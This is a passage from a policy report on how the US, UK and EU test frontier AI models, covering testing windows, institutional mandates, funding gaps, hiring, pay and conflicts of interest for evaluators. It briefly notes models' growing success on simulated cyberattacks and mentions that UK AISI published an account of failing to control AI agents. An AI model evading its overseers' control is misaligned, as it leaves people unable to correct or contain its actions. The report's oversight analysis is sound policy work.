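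Ten days is also too short to measure the model's abilities thoroughly for every risk. Testers would have to focus on perhaps two, such as hacking and biological weapons, and check the rest quickly. They would run a long simulated attack ten times rather than hundreds of times. They would have little time to read transcripts, although software can pick out suspicious ones. In two days of retesting, they could repeat the reported attacks and try some variations, but they could not look for new weaknesses that the fixes had created.

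Testers can save time by negotiating access and building simulations before the model arrives. If they wait, half the testing window may be gone before the first test. Running several tests at once would also save time, if there are enough staff to supervise them. I would not cut the retest to save time, because without it the government cannot tell whether its findings led to a safer model.

### Changes after release

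Test results apply only to the version of a model that the government received. In May 2026, a month after its first evaluation, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before.

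Test results from other models also go out of date quickly as a baseline. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' hacking abilities grow about 2.4-fold in half a year.

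A developer can also change a product's abilities without retraining the model, for example by giving it internet access, a larger token budget or a weaker filter. Testers can rerun a small fixed set of tests after each such change, which takes little work once the test environment exists. The access agreement should require the developer to tell testers about these changes.

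## Giving a testing body a mandate, money and independence

A developer can withdraw from a voluntary access agreement, and a government can ignore what its own testers find. How much a test matters therefore depends on how the testing body is set up: whether developers must hand over their models, whether the testers can delay a release, which department they belong to, who sets their standards, what they publish and who pays them. The United States has changed several of these arrangements since 2024 without passing a law.

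### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, has never had the power to require a developer to hand over a model. It announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

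By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

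Companies have good reason to cooperate, because they get free testing from people who can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which private evaluators usually lack. But a company can stop cooperating when the tests become inconvenient. Outsiders also cannot judge the 40 evaluations, because the centre has published few of them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that later in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described the new agreements.

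### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump gave the leading role in testing to other agencies. His White House order told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a voluntary process within 60 days. It works in four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model", and which models do.
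3. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order does not mention CAISI, as the centre was then called. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, when they design the process. But the order does not require the NSA to consult the department when it designates a model.

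A classified benchmark keeps the questions out of training data and hides from hostile states which abilities worry the United States most. The NSA also knows more about real cyberattacks than a civilian standards office does. But the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation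 also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

This is a cheap improvement, but the assessors would be more independent of AI companies than of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them and already pays for much of their work. An assessor would be more useful if it could also report to Congress, or publish an unclassified opinion on whether the benchmark measures what it should.

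### Delays that did not depend on a test

The order rules out compulsory licensing, but the government still held up releases in mid-2026. The Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

CAISI had little to do with either decision, according to Transformer. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among cabinet members, White House staff, business leaders and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks.

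Keeping the testers weak therefore still left officials able to stop a release, but let them do so without relying on a test. A company in Anthropic's position would be better off under a written rule that named the dangerous ability, the evidence required and the official responsible, because it could then dispute the evidence.

### The halt to public reports

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes the pause to officials' growing worry that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work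 that CAISI was already doing.

The security concern is a serious one, since a report on a model's hacking skills can also help criminals.

But this does not justify stopping every report, and the government has not done so. On July 23 UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. For comparison, it included average scores for the best American models on a simulated attack, so officials evidently thought some hacking results were safe to publish. NIST has also continued to publish guidance on testing models.

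Security is an even weaker reason for withholding results on propaganda, which seem unlikely to help a hacker. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to study how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the centre had stopped publishing them.

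Some Republicans also want CAISI to resume publishing its reports. In a June letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked that CAISI be free to publish its research "to the extent possible", though he accepted that hostile states might steal or sabotage AI technology and wanted the NSA involved. He argued that CAISI's findings help other researchers, and that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe products.

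Most of this disagreement is about detail and timing. The centre could publish its methods and general results by default, and withhold sensitive details until developers have fixed the problems.

### Three leaders in four months

The centre lost two directors while this was happening. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Khanna's letter calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place, but elsewhere cites reports that the White House ousted him. After Fall left, Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting head.

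CBS News (2026) reported that the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government promptly released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Around the end of October, the national cyber director's office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

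The testing body needs to keep its benchmark questions secret, but it can publish its procedure. Unless it does, the public cannot tell who decides that a model needs more work, what happens if a developer disagrees, or whether every company gets the same treatment.

The centre took its present name that autumn, when it still had no permanent director. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The story relied on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

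Critics fear political staff could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and the Mythos decision showed that the centre lacked influence when it was further from the president.

Two of the main proposals for strengthening the centre also call for close contact with senior officials. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have the director report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. Such contact is useful for telling the president about a dangerous model, but harmful if his staff use it to change a test result. A formal arrangement could let officials receive findings early but not edit them.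 If the arrangement is informal, outsiders have no way to check whether officials changed the findings.

### How the British and European bodies differ

UK AISI also cannot force a developer to hand over a model or delay its release. Its advantages are money, staff and influence. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only rough evidence of testing quality, because developers choose what to include and CAISI may have reported problems privately.

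UK AISI also publishes much more, including results for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on narrow hacking tasks and long simulated attacks. It has even published an account of its own failure to control agents in July.

UK AISI does all this despite being close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director used to be a chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. So a testing body can be close to the head of government and still publish. But no statute protects UK AISI, and a future prime minister could treat it as the White House has treated CAISI.

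The European AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and, through the European Commission, restrict or recall it. Its difficulty is having enough staff to use those powers. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but that included people working on research funding, innovation and other policy. Supervising dozens of model providers takes many specialists just to read their answers to its requests, before any testing starts.

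| | CAISSI | UK AISI | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to models** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory if the office requests it |
| **Power over releases** | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| **Where it sits** | NIST, in the Commerce Department | The British science and technology ministry | The European Commission |
| **Who sets the standard** | The NSA, for covered frontier models | UK AISI designs its own tests | The EU AI Act, with a Code of Practice |
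| **What it publishes** | Few evaluations since June 2026 | Regular test results | No evaluation of a model so far |
| **Money** | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |

None of the three has everything it needs. The EU has the strongest law, and Britain has the most productive testers. The US centre is weak but has the greatest potential, because most of the leading developers are within US jurisdiction.

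### How large the funding gap is

UK AISI has about six to eight times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI, so the claim that it has about ten times as much is somewhat too high. The Associated Press put CAISI's funding at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer counted $15 million for CAISI in 2026 because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It put UK AISI's funding at almost six times that, or just under $90 million.

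The two ratios differ mainly because of the loan, so the sources roughly agree on how much Britain spends. The ratio of eight is better for comparing the countries' regular commitments, since a centre cannot build a permanent staff on a loan. The ratio of six is better for comparing what the two bodies could spend in 2026.

UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. With six times the money, it has up to twice as much per employee, which it can spend on computing, outside contracts or better pay.

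### What Congress might provide

On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule stopped members from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the committee that controls spending.

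An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money through a separate appropriation. Even if Congress appropriated the full $20 million, the centre would have about a quarter of UK AISI's budget.

A statute would still help, because the president could no longer abolish the centre by himself and job candidates would have more reason to believe it would last. But the main problem in 2026 was that the White House removed a director and stopped reports while leaving the centre in place. To prevent that, the law would need to give the director a fixed term, require the centre to publish its results after a set delay, and require officials to give Congress a written reason whenever they withhold results.

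IFP recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, or about $457,000 per person, including computing and other costs. IFP would also let the centre place employees inside AI companies and pay outside evaluators. It thinks even these resources would fall well short if the government had to manage the risks of AI that does AI research. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also supports a much larger budget and has suggested $50 million to $100 million.

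These sums are small relative to the risks, but an office of this size could not sensibly spend eight times as much next year, because it would first have to find experts, get them security clearances and set up secure computers. A steady increase over three years would probably produce better tests than a sudden one, provided Congress committed to it in advance.

There is less agreement on where the centre should sit. The U.S. Department of Commerce expects the centre to develop evaluations and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These jobs can conflict, because a finding that an American model is dangerous would give foreign regulators a reason to restrict it.

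Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security research. IFP would keep the centre in Commerce, close to NIST's laboratories, the semiconductor subsidy office and the export control bureau. It also wants future executive orders to make Commerce the lead department on frontier AI, with the NSA concentrating on cybersecurity.

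IFP has the better argument for now. A move would disrupt an office that has already had three leaders in four months, and a new department would have its own conflicts. The War Department, for example, is a major customer for AI. Removing the duty to oppose foreign regulation would address the present conflict with less disruption.

### Compulsory tests with a deadline

The best-known plan for compulsory evaluation came from OpenAI, on the same day as Trump's order. OpenAI proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. A commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has the same title as OpenAI's plan and reprints its text, so readers can easily mistake the plan for the institute's own.

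The law would also set a deadline. If the centre missed it for lack of staff, computers or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026) points out in her commentary in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the requirement therefore has force only as far as the centre can keep up with every release.

Suppose one evaluation takes ten people 20 working days, which is close to the 30 calendar days in Trump's order, and the centre has 20 evaluators. It can then test two models at a time. If five developers each release four covered models a year, the staff can just manage the 20 evaluations in 200 working days, provided the models arrive in evenly spaced pairs. They probably won't, because competitors often release models within days of one another.

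| Models arriving together | Tested by the deadline | Released untested under OpenAI's plan | Longest wait if every model must be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 20 working days |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 40 working days |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60 working days |

A centre with only enough staff for an average month will therefore miss deadlines in a busy one. It would need 50 evaluators to test five models at once. At IFP's average cost, the extra 30 people would add about $14 million a year. In quieter months, they could retest older models, examine Chinese ones and prepare new tests.

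Because of the deadline in OpenAI's plan, a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny benefits if the centre is short of staff, and can time a release for when the testers are busy. Congress could also make the test optional in practice by cutting the centre's budget, without repealing the requirement.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example, one extension of 20 working days would give the centre enough time to test all three models in the second row and four of the five in the third. Developers would lose money when the centre was slow, which would give them a reason to lobby for its budget. Officials could use extensions to punish a company they disliked. Limiting them to one extension per model, with a published reason, would reduce that risk while still allowing the centre to test the model.

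OpenAI would partly address the staffing problem by making testing compulsory only once the centre had enough expertise and capacity, and it wants Congress to provide the money and hiring powers first. But it does not say how to judge when the centre is ready. Congress could settle this by requiring a trial period, in which the centre had to finish, for example, nine out of ten voluntary evaluations on time before testing became compulsory.

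Even a test that finishes on time might not stop a dangerous release. Khan accepts that publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for most risks, but points out that neither can undo a catastrophe. Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days after OpenAI made its proposal. Khan compares Anthropic's system to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

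If the government can block models rather than only advise on them, it needs better testers, because a false alarm could keep a useful model off the market for months. Testers can rarely show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so a law that put the burden on them to prove every model safe before release would in practice amount to a ban. A law would be much easier to apply if it let the government block a model only when testers had demonstrated a specific danger and the developer's safeguards had failed to contain it. The testing centre would still need enough staff to find the danger before the deadline.

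## Hiring and keeping technical staff

Funding for more evaluators only helps if a testing centre can hire and keep them. Winter and Bullock recommend that governments hire more experts than current rules require, so that enough are available in an emergency. But neither the United States nor the EU can currently fill its existing AI posts.

Low pay is the most obvious reason governments struggle to hire and keep technical staff. Hiring is also slow, the people who screen applicants often do not know the field, and security clearance can take months. Conflict-of-interest rules may force a recruit to sell shares, and a new government may abolish the job.

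### The pay gap

The General Schedule sets pay for most white-collar federal staff in the United States. Its maximum salary in 2026 is $197,200, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*. The Commerce Department's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026), which cover staff outside the General Schedule, have the same maximum. Senior scientific posts can pay up to $228,000, according to *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* lists a top rate of $253,100 for cabinet secretaries.

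Anthropic's engineers report median pay of about $557,000, nearly three times the General Schedule limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the federal limit (about $394,000 at 2026 rates) and senior researchers five times the limit or more (about $986,000 and up).

Bonuses close little of this gap. Agencies can pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute (Mahmood 2026). For an employee at the General Schedule limit, a 50% bonus would be $98,600. But total pay for a year, including bonuses, cannot exceed the cabinet secretaries' rate, so the employee could receive only $55,900 of the bonus that year.

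The British experience suggests that pay is only part of the problem. In 2025 UK AISI advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. The top salary, about $190,000, is slightly below the American pay limit, and more than half of it came from a special allowance for technical skills. Even so, UK AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The European AI Office offers less, hiring many of its technology specialists on contracts with basic pay starting at a little over €4,000 a month. However, staff on these contracts pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax, and many receive an allowance for living abroad.

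Researchers will accept less money for work they value. The Federation of American Scientists points out that many leading industry researchers have looked for university jobs, despite far lower salaries, for the freedom to publish. The US testing centre gave up some of its appeal to such researchers when it stopped publishing most of its evaluations.

### Slow hiring and screening by non-experts

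The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal year 2024, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*. The target is now 80 days, but a good engineer may accept another offer long before then.

Federal hiring is slow, and the wait does not produce better choices. For many federal jobs, applicants rate their own skills in a questionnaire, and a human resources specialist then compares their résumés with the job advertisement. An applicant who ticks "expert" for every skill can outrank a researcher who answers more carefully. The specialist may also reject someone whose résumé says "red-teaming" because the advertisement asked for "security testing".

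The remedy is to let people who do the work judge the applicants. The US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the White House, began trying this with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in 2019. Experts in the field read résumés and interviewed candidates before an agency drew up its final list. OPM now requires such reviews under its Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025. In 2024 agencies assessed applicants' actual competence for only about 20% of federal posts, and OPM wants to reach 75% in fiscal 2026 and 100% in 2027. It is still developing measures of success, so nobody can yet tell whether the new recruits are better.

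Expert screening also takes evaluators away from testing. If an evaluator spends 15 minutes on each of 200 résumés and an hour on each of 20 interviews, screening for one vacancy takes 70 hours, nearly two working weeks. Agencies can share lists of candidates who have already passed, as the *Merit Hiring Fact Sheet* (2025) encourages, so that a second agency can hire the runner-up without repeating the screening.

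### Clearances and job security

A top-secret clearance took roughly eight months on average in 2025. Almost all clearances also require US citizenship, which rules out many researchers at American AI companies. A testing centre can start new staff on unclassified work while they wait. But the June 2026 executive order made a classified benchmark the main test of models' hacking abilities, so uncleared staff cannot do some of the most important work.

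Government jobs used to offer security in return for lower pay, but that security is now harder to promise. About 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025 and agencies hired about 68,000, according to FedManager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*. The Office of Personnel Management had wanted one hire for every four departures, but the ratio was closer to one for every five.

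Collin Burns's removal in April also gives recruits from AI companies reason to worry that officials will hold their former employer against them. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that he lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

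### What American agencies can already do

Federal agencies have several ways around the ordinary rules, but each solves only part of the problem.

| Instrument | What it permits | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct-hire authority** | Hiring without formal ranking or veterans' preference | Does not raise pay |
| **Special pay** | Bonuses, and "critical position pay" for exceptional posts | Bonuses count towards the cap on total pay; critical pay above the cabinet rate needs the president's approval |
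| **Term appointment** | A job for a fixed period, normally one to four years | No right to a permanent post |
| **Intergovernmental Personnel Act** | Borrowing staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Excludes staff of AI companies |
| **Special government employee** | Up to 130 days' work a year alongside a private job | Part-time, with conflicts of interest |
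| **US Tech Force** | Central recruitment of early-career engineers for up to two years | Few senior specialists |
| **Tests set by experts** | Choosing candidates on demonstrated skill | Takes experts' time and does not raise pay |

OPM has approved direct hiring for technical AI roles through 2028. Mahmood found that agencies already use it often and concluded that attracting suitable candidates is harder than selecting them.

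The Intergovernmental Personnel Act makes pay less of a problem, because the home institution and the agency can share the cost and a professor can keep her university salary. But it doesn't cover companies, where most people with experience of frontier models work. Winter and Bullock would reform the Act so that agencies could borrow company employees too. Mahmood would instead extend a Pentagon exchange programme that already includes companies. In either case, the government would have to stop a company from placing its own employees in the office that tests its models.

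Special government employees can keep their private jobs, but their daily rates are low. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* lists about $349 to $630 a day for outside experts. An engineer at Anthropic's median pay earns about $2,140 per working day.

Agencies can also buy expertise through contractors, but OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told Congress that they cost 25% to 100% more than federal employees (FedManager's *Federal Hiring Push, Contractor Cuts, Faster Retirements*). He described many of them as full-time employees "in disguise". The agency also loses a contractor's knowledge when the contract ends.

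The Federation of American Scientists proposes a new federally funded research centre, run by an outside organisation and exempt from civil service pay scales. Recent centres of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up. The federation compares its proposal to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. That is about $186,000 per person including overheads, so even a centre exempt from federal pay scales would need Congress to provide enough money to pay industry salaries.

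### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring 1,000 early-career technologists into government. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, according to Mahmood.

The Tech Force programme was slow to bring people in. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that the programme had hired roughly 200 people by May, but only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by November, half the original goal of 1,000, which OPM says it will reach.

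The gap in May shows that much of the delay came after agencies had chosen their recruits. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, also complained that onboarding takes too long. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's cloud security programme, blamed veterans' preference, which gives eligible former service members an advantage in hiring. He was temporarily placed on leave because of his post on the subject, and that may discourage other officials from reporting hiring problems.

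The Tech Force is useful for building test environments, analysing transcripts and running routine evaluations. It is less suited to designing a new test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that takes experienced people. OPM's wider policy also favours early-career workers. Its August guidance told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans, but set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early-career (Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

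Testing bodies also compete with other agencies for these recruits. The Pentagon's "War Force" aims to recruit hundreds of engineers skilled in AI, machine learning and data systems (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*).

Someone on a two-year term may spend the first months waiting for a clearance, and an eight-month wait uses up a third of the term. A House bill from November 2026 would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse (2026), in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). This is an inexpensive way to keep people whom the government has already trained and cleared.

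Mahmood suggests that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's salary, which agencies now pay in full. For 1,000 fellows, that is $50,000 each, which implies an average salary of $150,000. The subsidy would encourage agencies to take more fellows but would not shorten onboarding.

### A reserve for emergencies

Winter and Bullock also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts the government could call in during an emergency. LawAI, where both work, published a report in 2025 on bringing technical talent into government for national security crises involving AI. Mahmood proposes a more detailed version, a Tech Force Reserve whose members would serve up to 130 days a year as special government employees. He would start with a $100 million programme at the Pentagon to cover pay and security clearances.

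At NIST's top daily rate, $100 million would pay about 1,200 reservists for the full 130 days. At Anthropic's median pay, it would cover about 360. Security clearances would reduce both numbers. Even the smaller number would be large for a field with so few specialists, so a pilot could cost much less.

Before an emergency, members of a reserve would need clearances, signed ethics agreements and some practice on the government's own systems, perhaps in a one-week exercise each year. Otherwise, paperwork would delay their work in a crisis. Their employers would also have to release them, but an emergency at one AI company may be when every AI company most needs its security staff. The government should therefore recruit many reservists from universities, outside evaluators and retired staff, and keep a list of which reservists could work on an incident at each company.

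### A "Highly Qualified AI Experts" authority

To give agencies permanent expertise, Mahmood proposes letting each one hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal hiring rules and pay ranges. He bases this on a 2003 Pentagon authority to hire "Highly Qualified Experts".

The number is about right, because a testing team needs only a few people who can design new tests and recognise a misleading result, and they can supervise many less experienced colleagues. But the Pentagon's authority caps total compensation far below what AI companies pay, so copying it exactly would speed up hiring without solving the pay problem. Congress would have to write a higher cap into the new law. Congress already lets the Securities and Exchange Commission and the banking regulators set their own pay scales because they compete with Wall Street for staff.

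### What earlier hiring drives achieved

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI started what the White House called an "AI talent surge". A year later, the White House said it had brought more than 250 AI specialists into government. That was quick by federal standards, but the specialists were spread across many agencies and most did not test frontier models.

Much of this effort did not last. In February 2025 the Trump administration began dismissing probationary employees, who have weak legal protection because they are new to their jobs, so the most recent recruits were at particular risk. In March it closed 18F, a group of government technologists who helped other agencies build and buy software. Courts ordered agencies to reinstate some of the dismissed staff, but people with other job offers had little reason to return. In December the same administration launched the Tech Force.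 At a graduation for another technology fellowship in July 2026, Kupor said the government had "starved for talent" (Robles (2026), in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

Technical staff hired under one administration may lose their jobs under the next. Fixed-term contracts that allowed dismissal only for misconduct or poor performance would give them some job security. These contracts would also make it harder to cut staff the agency no longer needed, so they should last three or four years at most.

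Britain did better by starting small and hiring senior people first. In June 2023 the department that set up UK AISI employed one frontier AI researcher. Less than a year later the institute had more than 30 technical staff, including Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Well-known researchers attract others who want to work with them. According to Winter and Bullock, both the Sunak and Starmer governments made hiring from frontier labs an official performance target, so ministers had a reason to approve exceptions on pay and procedure.

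The European AI Office had a slower start. It advertised for technology specialists in March 2024 and expected them to begin that autumn. Recruits generally need EU citizenship, which excludes many researchers in London, Europe's largest centre for AI research. Winter and Bullock say the office also faces political pressure to balance nationalities among its staff, but they give no figures on how many good candidates it has lost this way. EU law forbids reserving posts for particular nationalities, though it lets institutions correct significant imbalances. The Commission could correct them across its whole staff of more than 30,000 and exempt an office of about 100 specialists.

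### What a team of 100 would cost

Salaries affect a testing team's total cost less than the gap between government and industry pay suggests. The figures below are assumptions, though the lower salary is close to the federal limit and the higher one is close to the industry median. Benefits, offices and administration cost $110,000 per person in every case. Computing costs $10 million a year, enough for about 33 rounds of 3,000 long simulated attacks at the token price assumed earlier.

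| Annual cost | All at $190,000 | All at $500,000 | 20 at $500,000, 80 at $190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Salaries** | $19.0 million | $50.0 million | $25.2 million |
| **Benefits and overheads** | $11.0 million | $11.0 million | $11.0 million |
| **Computing** | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| **Total** | **$40.0 million** | **$71.0 million** | **$46.2 million** |

Neither the US testing centre's regular budget of $10 million nor the $20 million a year in the House bill would cover any of these teams. After computing costs, the $20 million would pay for about 33 people at the lower salary or 16 at the higher one. Either the $84 million proposed by the Institute for Progress or the $100 million in Representative Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would pay for any one of the three teams.

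The mixed team is the best value. Paying 20 experts industry salaries adds only $6.2 million to the cheapest option, and those experts would improve everyone else's work. However, an experienced federal scientist on $190,000 may resent working beside a newcomer on $500,000, and might leave. The agency could reduce this problem by letting existing staff apply for the higher-paid posts and take the same tests as outside candidates.

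Even a salary of $500,000 would not attract everyone, since some senior researchers earn twice that. But the government needs only 20 good people who want to do public work and can afford to, so it does not have to outbid every company.

### Shares in the companies they test

Federal law makes it a crime for a federal employee to take part in a government matter that affects her financial interests. There are exceptions for diversified funds and small holdings of publicly traded shares, but not for small holdings of shares in a private company. An evaluator with shares in a frontier developer therefore usually has to sell them or stay away from work that affects the company.

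The Federation of American Scientists notes that some top researchers hold equity in private companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them. An Anthropic engineer gets about half of her pay in equity, and she loses whatever has not vested when she leaves. She may also have to sell her vested shares at a bad time, or find that the company restricts sales.

Loose conflict-of-interest rules also cause problems. If an evaluator owned $2 million of a developer's shares and a bad test result cut their value by 10%, she would lose $200,000, which is more than a year's federal pay. Even if she judged the model honestly, the developer's competitors would have reason to distrust the result.

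Both American parties have faced accusations of this kind. David Sacks advised President Trump on AI as a special government employee while remaining a partner in his venture capital firm, under ethics waivers from the White House. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, an adviser to President Biden, used a little-known law to hire staff. Matheny and these staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later supported policies that Anthropic favoured. This does not prove the money influenced them, but an agency that borrows staff should publish who else pays them.

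The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, tightened its conflict-of-interest rules in February 2005 after reports that some of its scientists had taken large consulting fees from drug companies. The new rules banned such consulting and would have made thousands of staff sell drug and biotechnology shares. Scientists protested that the rules would drive people away. In August the agency kept the consulting ban but limited compulsory sales to about 200 senior officials with more than $15,000 in any one company. A testing body could similarly apply a strict rule to the people who judge models and a lighter one to those who maintain its computers.

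The cleanest solution for evaluators is to sell their shares and defer the tax. The US government can already let an employee who has to sell shares postpone the capital gains tax if she puts the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Special government employees do not qualify, so Congress would have to extend the benefit to members of a reserve. Britain applied a similar rule to Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies who led the task force that became UK AISI. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building the most advanced models.

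Recusing evaluators from testing a former employer's models works only if the team is large enough. If 20 evaluators come in equal numbers from five developers, 16 remain to test each developer's models. But if a centre has only two biological weapons experts and both came from OpenAI, nobody can test OpenAI's models for that risk. US ethics rules generally expect employees to avoid matters involving a former employer for a year, but their agency can make an exception. An agency that does so should record the reason and have someone who came from a different company check the employee's conclusions.

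**Blind trusts** reduce conflicts of interest less than their reputation suggests. An official hands her investments to a trustee, who manages them without telling her what he buys or sells, but she still knows what she put in. If it was all stock in one AI company, she has a conflict until the trustee sells it, so she might as well sell it herself.

**Cooling-off periods.** An evaluator who has sold all her shares may still hope that a developer will hire her. Evidence from other regulators is mixed on how much this hope affects decisions. In a 2018 study, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2014 study of American banking regulators found that more staff left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks were paying for expertise instead of rewarding leniency.

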